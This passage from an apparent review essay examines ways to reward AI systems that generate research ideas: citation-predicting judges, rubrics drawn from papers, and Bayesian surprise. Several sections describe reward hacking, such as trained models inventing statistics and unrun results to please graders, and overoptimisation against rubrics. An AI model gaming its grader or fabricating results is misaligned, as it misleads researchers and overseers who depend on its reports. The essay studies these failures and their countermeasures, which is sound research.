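| Average score (0–100) | 2026 papers | AI proposals with a match | AI proposals without a match |
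|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

Zhong and colleagues read this as evidence that the unmatched proposals are weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities. The scores for expected success support that reading, but the overall ratings of the two groups, each with 48 proposals, differ by only 1.3 points. Reviewers in the Stanford studies were also poor at predicting whether an idea would work. The reviewers here recognised most of the AI proposals, labelling them as AI-generated in 86% of reviews, but they wrongly gave the human papers the same label in 39%.

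Averages can also hide overlooked opportunities, which would be a few excellent proposals among many poor ones. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall rating of 75 and thought it was a human paper. A single high rating proves little, and somebody would have to carry out the best unmatched proposals to find out whether the community had missed anything.

The ranking of models gives a stronger reason not to use matching as a reward. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas, but reviewers gave its proposals by far the lowest average rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest rating, 46.9, and was among the worst at matching. Perhaps vague proposals are easier to match than precise ones.

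*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) combines matching with impact. An idea scores well if it resembles papers from the following 30 months that were cited or appeared at good venues. Ideas from a system that could search the literature scored 2.5 times as high as ideas from one that could not, while an LLM judge's ratings of the two did not differ significantly. The scores also had a correlation of −0.29 with an LLM judge's novelty ratings. Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That fits the evidence about novelty judges, but the correlation could also be negative because the measure penalises real novelty, since an idea far from anything researchers did next has few later papers to match.

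### The case for using the record

The strongest practical argument for these labels is that they already exist. Ten researchers supplied only 92 pairs for TASTE, while Tong and colleagues got 720,341 pairs from citation counts. Gong and colleagues trained 24 models, three for each field, for about $80 in fees and 72 hours of computing on a single high-end chip.

The labels also combine the judgement of many people. Individual reviewers often disagree, but a paper with 300 citations has been useful, or at least noticeable, to hundreds of authors who did not have to mention it. Gong and colleagues argue similarly for journals that the publishing system as a whole has a consistent standard that no single reviewer can put into words, and that a model can learn it from examples.

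The record has the further advantage of including what happened after someone had the idea. Reviewers of a proposal have to imagine the results, while people who cite a paper have seen them. In principle, a judge trained on citations could learn which kinds of ideas tend to work.

### Objections to citations as a label

That last advantage is also a problem, because the judge sees the results too. An abstract usually says what the researchers found, and "we double the accuracy of the best existing method" is a good reason to expect citations. A hypothesis that nobody has tested has no such results to judge. A model rewarded by this judge might also learn to describe expected results as if it had already obtained them. Gong and colleagues partly address this by removing methods and results from their pitches, but the pitches still come from finished articles, whose authors may have rewritten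 the question to suit the answer.

Citations also depend on attention. Researchers cite popular datasets and convenient software whether or not they contain an interesting idea, and they cite more papers on subjects that many people are working on. Tong and colleagues describe a case in which the Judge compared a new algorithm for training language models with a method for generating training data. It correctly chose the algorithm, partly on the grounds that algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a sensible way to predict citations, but the same reasoning would apply to a mediocre algorithm.

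Tong and colleagues tested some simpler versions of this objection. They made 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, subfield and three-month period, so that a famous name or university could not decide the outcome. They also made 245 pairs of papers on very similar topics. Training improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points on both sets, so the Judge has learned more than who is famous and which broad subjects are popular.

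The model also got better at predicting which papers attracted attention online, reaching 86.3% for scores that count mentions in news, social media, policy documents and patents. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that its judgement generalises, but we would equally expect this improvement from a model that had learned to recognise attention-grabbing papers.

Combining several measures does not necessarily produce a better one. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) scores papers in six disciplines on an index with seven components, drawn from publication databases. Models generally did better when they could use bibliometric tools, which look up data about publications. This may reflect access to the data behind the index more than taste. An index built from publication data can also count the same bias several times.

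Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some good papers get few citations at first and become influential much later. A judge trained on early citation counts would learn to give such papers lower scores. A laboratory could wait longer before counting citations, but it would then be training the judge on what was fashionable in an earlier decade.

The most serious gap is that unpublished ideas have no label. Every paper in the training data describes work that somebody thought worth doing, finished and wrote up. The data leaves out failed experiments that were never published, proposals that funders rejected, and ideas that nobody had time to try. A judge trained to tell a paper with 200 citations from one with 50 therefore gets no training in telling ideas that work from ideas that don't. Journal tiers have the same gap, because even the lowest tier includes only articles that a journal accepted.

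Training on past choices can also preserve past mistakes. Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit reviewers' bias towards incremental work.

Citations may become a worse label as language models write more papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models real papers on one topic, hid information such as the authors' status, and let them cite only a few. Models from different companies shared a single set of preferences, which the study did not detect in human experts who chose from the same papers. More than half of the excess concentration in citations remained when several models were mixed. The experiment covered only choices among papers supplied to the model, and authors may overrule a model's suggestions. But if they often accept them, a judge trained on future citations will partly learn language models' preferences, and citation counts will overstate the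 number of independent opinions behind them.

### Learning one researcher's taste

Another reply to these objections is to learn what a particular researcher wants to work on instead of looking for a single standard. The labels then come from that researcher's ratings of proposals, so they can cover unpublished ideas.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, asked seven quantum algorithms researchers to each make 15 choices between pairs of proposals. Their system scores every proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance, and weights the criteria differently for different people. Suppose proposal A scores 5 for novelty and 2 for generality, while B scores 3 and 5. Someone who gives novelty a weight of 0.8 and generality 0.2 would prefer A, by 4.4 to 3.4. With equal weights, B would score higher,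 by 4 to 3.5. The system can also add rules for preferences that depend on context.

Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, which no single ranking can reproduce. On ten new pairs per person, the system scored 0.693, on a scale where tossing a coin would score 0.5 and confident choices count for more. But it had scored 0.680 before learning anything about the individuals. The difference is equivalent to about one choice in 70, so nearly all of its success came from preferences the researchers shared. When Fan and colleagues started from Scientific Judge instead of their own general model, the final score was 0.644, which is also too close to 0.693 to conclude much from so few choices.

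A live trial was somewhat more encouraging. Twenty researchers from several fields browsed proposals from either the personalised system or an ordinary prompt containing the same history of choices. When the two systems disagreed and the researcher showed more interest in one proposal, the personalised system had chosen that proposal 68% of the time.

Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected far more ratings per person in *TIGER*. Two PhD researchers and three language models each scored 2,000 AI-generated ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores and tested how well it predicted the other raters' scores. The table shows pairwise accuracy for the two researchers and one of the language models.

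| Whose preferences | Reward model trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| PhD 2 | 74.6% | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.7% | 60.0% | 91.7% |

A model trained on one PhD researcher's ratings predicted the other's almost as well as a model trained on the other's own ratings. A model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings did about as well as guessing for both. Two people are too few to show how much researchers' tastes vary in general, but here the language model differed from the two researchers much more than they differed from each other. This is a reason to be cautious about the Thinker's results, because language models supplied both the reward and the final grades.

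Gu and colleagues also used each reward model to train a small idea generator. To keep persuasive wording from raising the scores, another model first rewrote each idea in neutral language, and a separate judge deducted points for faults such as invented gaps in the literature or expected results presented as facts. The PhD researchers preferred their own generator's idea to one from GPT-4.1 in 19 and 17 of 30 comparisons. Neither result is clearly better than chance, and GPT-4.1 is much older than today's best models.

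Even a perfect model of one researcher's taste would repeat that researcher's mistakes. Citations can show the researcher that many others found a dismissed idea useful, but a model trained only on the researcher's own ratings never gets that correction.

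## Training on rubrics taken from published papers

A paper's text records the researchers' goals, their constraints and the precautions they needed, while citation-based rewards reduce the paper to a single number. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) turned these details into rubrics and used them to train a language model to write research plans. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained models on rubric scores, for medical and scientific questions that are hard to mark simply right or wrong.

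### From a paper to a reward

Goel and colleagues' method has five steps:

1. Llama 4 Maverick reads a paper and picks out up to three insights. For each one, it writes a research goal, 15 criteria for a good plan and a sample solution.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 cuts each list to ten criteria and keeps the best goal from each paper.
3. The model in training, Qwen3-30B, sees only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words.
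4. A frozen copy of Qwen3-30B, which does not change during training, marks the plan. It sees the ten criteria and the sample solution. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also meets seven general guidelines, for example that it is specific, well justified and no more expensive than necessary.
5. The reward is the share of criteria satisfied, minus 1 if the plan is too long. A plan that satisfies six of the ten earns 0.6, or −0.4 if it exceeds the limit.

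One goal, taken from a machine-learning paper, concerns the documentation that tells language models how to use software tools. People wrote it for other people, and it is often incomplete or wrong. The plan must describe an automatic system that improves the documentation by learning from models' attempts to use the tools. The criteria include these four:

- The system needs no manual work.
- It can handle many tools without using much more computing.
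- It explores a diverse range of ways to use the tools.
- It decides when to stop revising by comparing consecutive versions of the documentation.

The first two requirements are almost explicit in the goal, but the writer has to think of the other two. The untrained model proposed recording how models already used the tools, but no way to try unusual uses. Claude Sonnet 4 marked four of the ten criteria as satisfied, and GPT-5 Thinking marked two.

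### Why the grader has an advantage

The writer has to realise that the system should try unusual uses, while the grader only has to check whether the plan includes them. A student who could not have answered an exam question can often mark other people's answers with the official solution. In the same way, a copy of the model can usefully correct a writer no more capable than itself. Wei describes the same front-loading for programming tests, but here the researchers who wrote the paper did the difficult part without intending to write a test.

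The criteria help with only part of the grading. When three leading models graded the same plans, they agreed fairly well on whether a plan covered everything in a criterion, with scores of 0.57 to 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement was at most about 0.35 on whether a plan contained overlooked flaws or had a good rationale. A grader can use the criteria to know what to look for, but not to determine whether the proposed solution would work.

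Both the paper's criteria and the general guidelines still contributed to training. In a test with a smaller model, the share of criteria satisfied rose from 12% to 30% with the full method, but only to about 20% when the grader used one without the other. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar method with rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The trained model also improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to those documents.

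### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, to compare plans from the trained and untrained models. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, at 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. They rated the plans before seeing the rubric, so they were not simply applying it.

They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, with a margin of about five points. Its average score was 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model. The experts also compared the plans on five specific qualities:

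| Quality | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77% |
| Likely to produce better results | 73% |
| Scientifically sound | 73% |
| Clear to carry out | 44% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36% |

Training therefore made the plans more thorough but more complicated. The conference version of *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of Grok-4-Thinking, a much larger 2025 model, for 59.6% of goals.

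No experts judged the medical plans or those based on new arXiv papers. Goel and colleagues had three leading models apply the rubrics. They report relative gains of about 22% in machine learning, 14% in medicine and 12% on the arXiv papers. The same models also compared the plans without seeing the criteria.

| Field | Criteria satisfied before training | After | Trained plan preferred without the criteria: GPT-5 Thinking | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
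|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 25.6% | 31.4% | 62% | 80% | 52% |
| Medicine | 39.6% | 45.0% | 61% | 69% | 29% |
| New arXiv papers | 27.3% | 30.6% | 56% | 65% | 29% |

The arXiv test papers appeared after the models' release, so memorization can't explain the gain. But the judges disagreed about whether the medical and arXiv plans had improved overall, and their average score for the arXiv plans rose only from 6.83 to 6.92 out of 10. The evidence that training produced better plans is therefore much weaker outside machine learning.

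The model trained on medical papers also did better on arXiv goals than the model trained on arXiv papers. Goel and colleagues take this as a sign that training teaches general features of good plans, but it could also have taught general features that graders score highly.

### What the rubric does not grade

The model never chooses the research goal, so training with this reward cannot improve the questions it asks. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave judgements of novelty and value to the researcher who sets the goal. In the earlier blood-pressure example, an excellent plan for testing whether the drug works in 55-year-olds could score higher than a rougher plan for testing whether it slows kidney disease, even if the kidney experiment were the better use of the laboratory's three months.

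The rubric also reflects how one group of researchers solved the problem. For example, a system could stop revising its documentation when further changes no longer helped models complete new tasks. That might work better than comparing consecutive versions, but it would fail the fourth criterion above. The experts considered 84% of the criteria at least necessary for a good plan and the rest optional or worse.

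Claude judged that even the sample solutions, which Llama 4 Maverick wrote with access to the paper and the criteria, satisfied only 24% of the criteria. Goel and colleagues blame vague summaries. If that is right, a plan's score depends heavily on how much detail it includes, and a good idea described briefly will score badly.

### Scoring the ideas inside a proposal

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) reward the ideas more directly. "Night science" is the loose, intuitive side of discovery, as opposed to methodical testing. Their model receives only the title of a US National Science Foundation grant in computing, engineering or mathematics, and writes a proposal with several phases. While writing, it can search for papers, simulate a debate between experts or reverse a common assumption, and it sets how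 adventurous each of these steps is.

GPT-4.1 then splits the proposal into its component ideas and gives three kinds of score from 1 to 5. Precedence measures how far an idea is from earlier work, which GPT-4.1 judges by comparing each idea with one retrieved paper. Feasibility measures how practical and specific the experimental plan is. Relevance measures how well the idea addresses the problem in the title.

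The reward uses the average precedence and relevance but the lowest feasibility, because one impossible phase can ruin a project. The three results count equally. Here is an invented example:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedence | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 (average) |
| Relevance | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 (average) |
| Feasibility | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 (lowest) |

The proposal scores 3 overall. Without Phase 3, its boldest idea, it would score 3.5, 4.5 and 4, for an overall score of 4. The reward therefore favours dropping that idea, which is sensible if the idea is impossible but a mistake if GPT-4.1 has underestimated it.

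A grant title leaves more room to choose a specific question than Goel and colleagues' detailed goals do, so this reward grades part of that choice. But the general topic still comes from an already funded grant, and none of the three scores measures how much the idea would matter if it worked. The precedence score also relies on a language model's novelty judgement, which can change with the wording of the prompt.

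Kargupta and colleagues tested the trained model by comparing its proposals with reference proposals that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from each grant's records and related papers. GPT-5.1 rated the 8-billion-parameter model's proposal more original than the reference in 56% of comparisons, up from 2.5% for the untrained model. Scientific Judge, the citation predictor from Tong and colleagues, ranked the trained model's proposal higher in 30% of comparisons, up from 0.5%.

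These gains are large, but one language model judged novelty for the training reward and another judged originality in the test. Two people checked 33 of the comparisons, and GPT-5.1's originality judgements matched theirs 72% of the time. Some of those comparisons were probably easy, because they included proposals from untrained models, which nearly always lost.

### How a grader's small errors become large ones

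*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an LLM judge's score as a sum:

$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

The bias is a consistent preference for something other than quality, such as length, and it is the part a model can learn to exploit.

Suppose a grader mistakes invented statistics for careful detail, and one in 1,000 of the untrained model's plans contains them. The error then becomes more damaging as the search gets larger:

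1. If a researcher asks the grader to pick the best of four plans, there is only a 0.4% chance that any of them contains invented statistics. The error hardly matters.
2. If the grader picks the best of 1,000 plans, the chance is 63%. If the undeserved bonus is large, one of those plans will win.
3. In training, suppose each step covers 64 goals with eight plans each. One of the 512 plans will contain invented statistics about every second step, and its high reward makes similar plans more likely.
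4. If each step raised the odds of invented statistics by 10%, they would appear in 1% of plans after 24 steps and in half of them after 73.
5. The score keeps rising as the habit spreads. If the statistics take up space that useful content needs, the plans get worse at the same time.

At step 24, someone who read 50 plans would probably not see a single case, so an early inspection could easily miss the problem.

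Trained models' plans can contain invented results. A tuberculosis plan published by Goel and colleagues, written by their trained model, includes a statistically significant result for an analysis that nobody had run. It also contains a claim that a newer test would raise the share of cases detected from 58% to 92% and reduce missed cases by 67%, although those detection rates imply a reduction of 81%. The untrained model's plan for the same goal contains no invented results. A version of Kargupta and colleagues' model also generated a claim that a teaching method it had just proposed had greatly improved students' retention. These are single examples, and neither study measured how common the problem was.

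### Measuring the rise and fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this process in a simplified setting. Human labels were too expensive to collect in sufficient numbers, so a "gold" reward model took the place of people. The researchers trained other reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and tracked what happened to the gold score. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, the gold score followed the curve

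$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors outweigh it. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, true quality peaks at a distance of 5 and returns to its starting level at 10. Reinforcement learning gave a different formula but a similar rise and fall.

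*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same pattern appears in methods without a separate reward model, and that the 2022 study found no clear law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Since the gold standard was itself a model, developers can't use the curve to find where people would see quality peak.

Goel and colleagues saw similar signs with rubrics. The frozen grader's scores rose throughout training, but from about step 120 the scores Claude gave no longer followed them. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which the researchers suspect inflated the frozen grader's scores. On cost and effort, the frozen grader's scores rose while Claude's fell, and the experts' low ratings for feasibility suggest that the decline was real.

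### Two ways to exploit a rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then checked the grader's scores.

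They looked at criteria that the model had only just begun to satisfy, according to its own grader. With the weak grader in medicine, the whole panel rejected 39% of these newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Typical errors were accepting answers that met only half of a two-part criterion or that were on the right topic but never made the required claim.

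The other problem remained with the stronger grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers for 86% of questions, but judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers for 78%. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

A likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but they can't anticipate every false statement it might add.

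This seems to conflict with the experts' preference for Goel and colleagues' trained model. But Goel and colleagues limited the length of plans, told the grader to look for flaws and stopped training early, any of which could have helped. Mahmoud and colleagues used language models rather than people as final judges, and trained each version only once.

### Countermeasures and their limits

The simplest countermeasure is to stop training before quality falls. Goel and colleagues used Claude's rubric scores to choose step 100 for their machine-learning model. These scores were an imperfect guide, because Claude agreed with the majority of experts only half the time when comparing whole plans, while GPT-5 Thinking agreed 75% of the time.

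Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They measure how differently the model would answer if it could see the rubric. When that difference stops shrinking, the model has stopped learning the rubric's criteria. In all four of their main runs, the signal identified a point within 100 steps of the best result, as judged by the panel. But because the signal uses the same rubric, it can't show that the rubric is missing an important criterion.

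Developers can also penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. This limits overoptimisation but can prevent real improvement. When Goel and colleagues removed such a penalty from their smaller model's training, the share of criteria that Claude marked as satisfied rose from 23% to 30%, and they saw no obvious exploitation in the plans.

Stronger graders make fewer mistakes that a model can exploit. GPT-OSS-120B gave about a seventh as many wrong marks as GPT-4o-mini. But a company training the most capable model has no stronger one to use as a grader, and Goel and colleagues say it would need human experts instead. Combining several graders helps when they make different mistakes, but LLM judges often make the same ones, and graders using the same rubric are all affected by what it leaves out.

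Other methods change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out random criteria at each training step, so that the model optimises against a changing list. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, which should help with faults that a person or model can anticipate.

Fresh human labels are the most direct remedy, because experts can examine the model's current output and notice habits that the original grader missed. But repeating Goel and colleagues' comparison at ten points during training would take 2,250 expert hours. Annotators may also use language models. One did during a pilot, so the researchers hid instructions in white text to catch anyone else who pasted the task into a model.

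Even careful experts judged only the text of the plans, which nobody carried out. In the Stanford studies, reviewers' scores for proposals only weakly predicted the scores of the finished projects. A model trained on a steady supply of new expert ratings could therefore still learn to write plans that impress experts but fail in the laboratory.

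## Scoring a hypothesis by how much its test would change belief

Citation counts and rubrics drawn from published papers favour hypotheses that resemble work people have already valued. Statisticians offer a more general approach, scoring a hypothesis by how much its test would change what we believe. This requires only the probability of the hypothesis before and after the test, not examples of good hypotheses.

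### Expected information and realised surprise

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's mathematics of communication to define how much information we can expect from an experiment. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. Suppose we give a hypothesis a probability $p$, and a decisive test will show for certain whether it is true. The expected information is

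$$I(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

Bayesian surprise, which Itti and Baldi proposed in 2005, measures how much the actual result changed our beliefs. It is the KL divergence between our beliefs after and before the result. For a decisive test, this is $\log_2(1/p)$ if the hypothesis is true and $\log_2(1/(1-p))$ if it is false. Expected information is the average of these two surprises, weighted by their probabilities.

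| Belief before the test | Surprise if true | Surprise if false | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 5% | 4.3 bits | 0.07 bits | 0.29 bits |

A system rewarded for expected information would test hypotheses with a 50% chance of being true, while one rewarded for its single most surprising result would test less likely ones. Twenty tests of 50% hypotheses yield 1 bit each, or 20 bits in total. Twenty tests of 5% hypotheses yield only about 6 bits in total on average, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of them yields 4.3 bits.

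If the reward is total surprise, the two systems should make the same choice, provided their probabilities are accurate. But suppose a model assigns 5% probability to claims that are true half the time. Its expected surprise is 0.29 bits per test, but the actual average is about 2.2. A search that learns from realised surprise will therefore move towards subjects where the model's probabilities are wrong. That is useful if everyone else is wrong too, but much less useful if the model's probabilities don't reflect published results.

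### How AutoDiscovery measures a belief

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, describe a system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst that searches datasets for surprising results. Nobody gives it a research question. In the original version, it scored each hypothesis in four steps:

1. GPT-4o answered 30 times whether the hypothesis was true. Its answers could vary because the model samples its words partly at random.
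2. AI agents planned an analysis of the dataset, wrote the code, ran it and reviewed the result.
3. GPT-4o saw the result and answered another 30 times.
4. The system combined both sets of answers, and counted a surprise if the average belief had crossed 50%.

The calculation also adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" answer, to represent having no opinion at the start. If 6 of the first 30 answers are "true", the belief before the analysis is 7/32, or 22%. If 27 of the next 30 are "true", the belief afterwards is 34/62, or 55%, which counts as a surprise.

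The calculation keeps the first 30 answers because GPT-4o's later answers otherwise reflected too little of its earlier belief. It initially gave a probability of 96% to the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. When Agarwal and colleagues showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers fell to 51%, about what you would expect with no earlier belief. Combining both sets of answers gave 74%.

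Counting only beliefs that cross 50% can reward a small change and ignore a large one. A change from 14 "true" answers to 17 counts as a surprise, but a change from 0 to 29 does not, because the combined belief reaches only 48%. A revision in February 2026 fixed this by making the reward grow with the change in average belief. The model now also chooses among five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or declines to comment.

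### Searching for more surprises

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis builds on the results above it. To decide which branch to extend, the original version gave each one the score

$$\frac{\text{surprises in the branch}}{n} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of visits to the branch, $N$ is the number of visits to its parent, and $C$ sets how strongly the search favours branches it has barely explored. Suppose $C$ is 1 and the parent has 12 visits. A branch with 6 surprises in 10 visits scores 1.30, while one with 1 surprise in 2 visits scores 2.08. The search extends the second branch, because two visits are too few to show whether it is worse.

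Agarwal and colleagues tested the system on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods and came first on 17 datasets. These results show only that the search is good at increasing its own score, so the researchers also asked people.

### Whether people shared the surprise

Three people rated each of 1,620 hypotheses, which came from searches using four rewards. One reward was Bayesian surprise, and the other three were a language model's direct judgments of whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. The table shows the average human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

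| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model says it is surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model says it is interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model says it is useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in belief therefore worked far better than asking a model whether it was surprised. But the 67% needs some caution. People in the survey said how likely they thought each hypothesis was, so a surprise presumably means that the analysis contradicted their answer. Random guesses would be contradicted about half the time.

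Agarwal and colleagues recruited their raters, whom they call domain experts, through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants. The raters needed a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or natural science, although many of the datasets came from economics and behavioural science. They typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses.

The ratings for interest are more discouraging, because people found the hypotheses about equally interesting whichever reward had guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest is too subjective to be a useful reward. Surprise and interest may instead be different qualities. We can't tell from the survey, because raters apparently judged interest without seeing the results, and a dull-sounding hypothesis can become interesting when it unexpectedly turns out to be true.

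### Surprises that come from ignorance or error

Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) reports that the system found that breast tumours with mutations in the gene PIK3CA had fewer mutations in TP53 than chance would predict. The system's belief in this hypothesis rose from 50% to 82%, and oncologists working with Ai2 found the pattern striking. But *Breast Cancer*, a review from 2020, describes an earlier analysis that found partial exclusivity between the two mutations. The system's belief therefore changed at least partly because it did not account for published work.

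Ai2 suggests that the two mutations may have the same effect, or that cells with both may die. A simpler explanation is that the data mixes different kinds of tumour. According to the review, TP53 mutations occur in about 17% of luminal A tumours and 88% of basal-like ones. Any mutation found mainly in luminal A tumours would therefore tend to appear without a TP53 mutation, even if the two genes had nothing to do with each other.

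This method can also count the same discovery as surprising more than once. If an analysis shows that richer families save more, finding the same pattern among married families should no longer be very surprising. The original system scored every hypothesis against the model's initial beliefs, so it did not account for earlier findings. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) asked experts about hypotheses that had been scored as surprising. The experts judged that earlier findings had already pointed to the answer for 13 of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

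Showing the model the 25 most similar earlier findings reduced the average number of surprises from 85 to 53 per 200 hypotheses. Agarwal and colleagues describe the difference, about 37%, as spurious surprises, but it is a net figure. About 53% of the original surprises disappeared, while new ones equal to 16% of the original number appeared.

Using the updated beliefs as the reward did not improve the search on its own. The search found 31% more surprises when the researchers also removed duplicates, favoured hypotheses unlike earlier ones, and skipped those where earlier findings had already moved the belief by more than 20 percentage points. The last rule can exclude hypotheses that would be especially informative to test, because earlier findings can move the belief in the wrong direction.

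Faulty analyses are harder to deal with. Two annotators checked 175 experiments from one dataset and judged 98% of them faithfully implemented. But selecting for surprise concentrates the remaining errors, and even correct code produces false positives. Suppose the system tests 1,000 hypotheses that each have a 5% chance of being true, and the analysis detects all of the roughly 50 true ones. If it also wrongly supports 5% of the 950 false ones, that adds about 48, so nearly half of the surprising confirmations are wrong.

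With accurate probabilities, a positive result should raise belief in one of these hypotheses only to about 51%. A model that accepts the analysis at face value will change its belief far more than it should. Combining the result with the earlier belief helps, but by default the system gives both sets of answers equal weight, however reliable the analysis is.

AutoDiscovery uses surprise to guide a search but doesn't train the model on it. Training would add another risk, because if surprise were measured against the model's own beliefs, the model could earn more reward by confidently predicting the wrong result. Developers could take the beliefs from a separate, frozen model, but the model in training could still learn which subjects the frozen model predicts poorly.

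### From surprise to a useful result in breast cancer

*Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*, by Majumder, Linak and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence that the method can find something useful. The researchers gave AutoDiscovery extensively studied data on 1,097 patients from The Cancer Genome Atlas. Without guidance, the system tested 100 hypotheses at about $0.19 each. The analyses raised its belief in 27 of them, but the researchers judged none of the 27 clinically useful.

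An oncologist then spent about four hours writing short comments on the 27 hypotheses, one of which was a duplicate. Using those comments, the system tested another 500 hypotheses. Belief in thirteen of them rose by more than 20 percentage points. One that stood out was that two genes that help restrain immune cells are more active in lobular breast tumours than in the more common ductal type. Some cancer drugs work by removing this restraint, but several trials of them have excluded patients with lobular cancer. Lobular cancer makes up roughly 15% of US breast cancer diagnoses (Ai2, 2026).

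Majumder and colleagues found the same difference in a second dataset of 74 lobular and 696 ductal tumours, but it was small. The median activity of one gene was 5.54 in lobular tumours and 5.48 in ductal ones. They also found more of the relevant immune cells in tissue from 12 lobular tumours than in healthy breast tissue. This supports the idea that lobular tumours attract immune cells, but it can't confirm the original hypothesis because the comparison did not include ductal tumours.

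Earlier studies of the same atlas had also suggested a stronger immune response in lobular cancer, so the finding was not entirely new. The study doesn't show how much the oncologist's comments helped, because the second run also tested five times as many hypotheses as the first. Still, the system brought a neglected and potentially important question to the attention of people who could investigate it, using about $100 of computing and a few hours of an expert's time.

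### Why a coin toss scores so well

Before a fair coin lands, the hypothesis that it will show heads has a probability of 50%. Looking at the coin settles the question and provides 1 bit of information, but nobody cares about the answer. A system could generate many questions like this from a dataset, such as whether people with even record numbers have a higher average income in the sample than people with odd ones.

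The two blood-pressure drug hypotheses from the first section show that this score is incomplete. Hypothesis A, that the drug works in 55-year-olds, is 98% likely to be true, so a decisive test would provide about 0.14 bits of expected information. Hypothesis B, that the drug slows a kidney disease, is 10% likely, and its test would provide about 0.47 bits. B therefore scores higher than A, but the coin toss scores higher than both.

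Decision theory adds importance by asking what people would do with the result. *Changes in Utility as Information* measures information by how much it improves a decision maker's prospects. Subtracting the cost of the test gives its net value:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{best outcome when deciding after the test}\right] - \text{best outcome when deciding now} - \text{cost}$$

Each "best outcome" is the expected benefit of the best available choice. Suppose that giving patients a drug that works is worth 100 units, giving them one that fails is worth −20, and giving them nothing is worth 0. Each drug test subtracts 1 unit, and looking at the coin subtracts nothing.

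| Test | Expected information | Deciding now | Deciding after the test | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: works in 55-year-olds | 0.14 bits | 97.6 | 98.0 | −0.6 |
| B: slows kidney disease | 0.47 bits | 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
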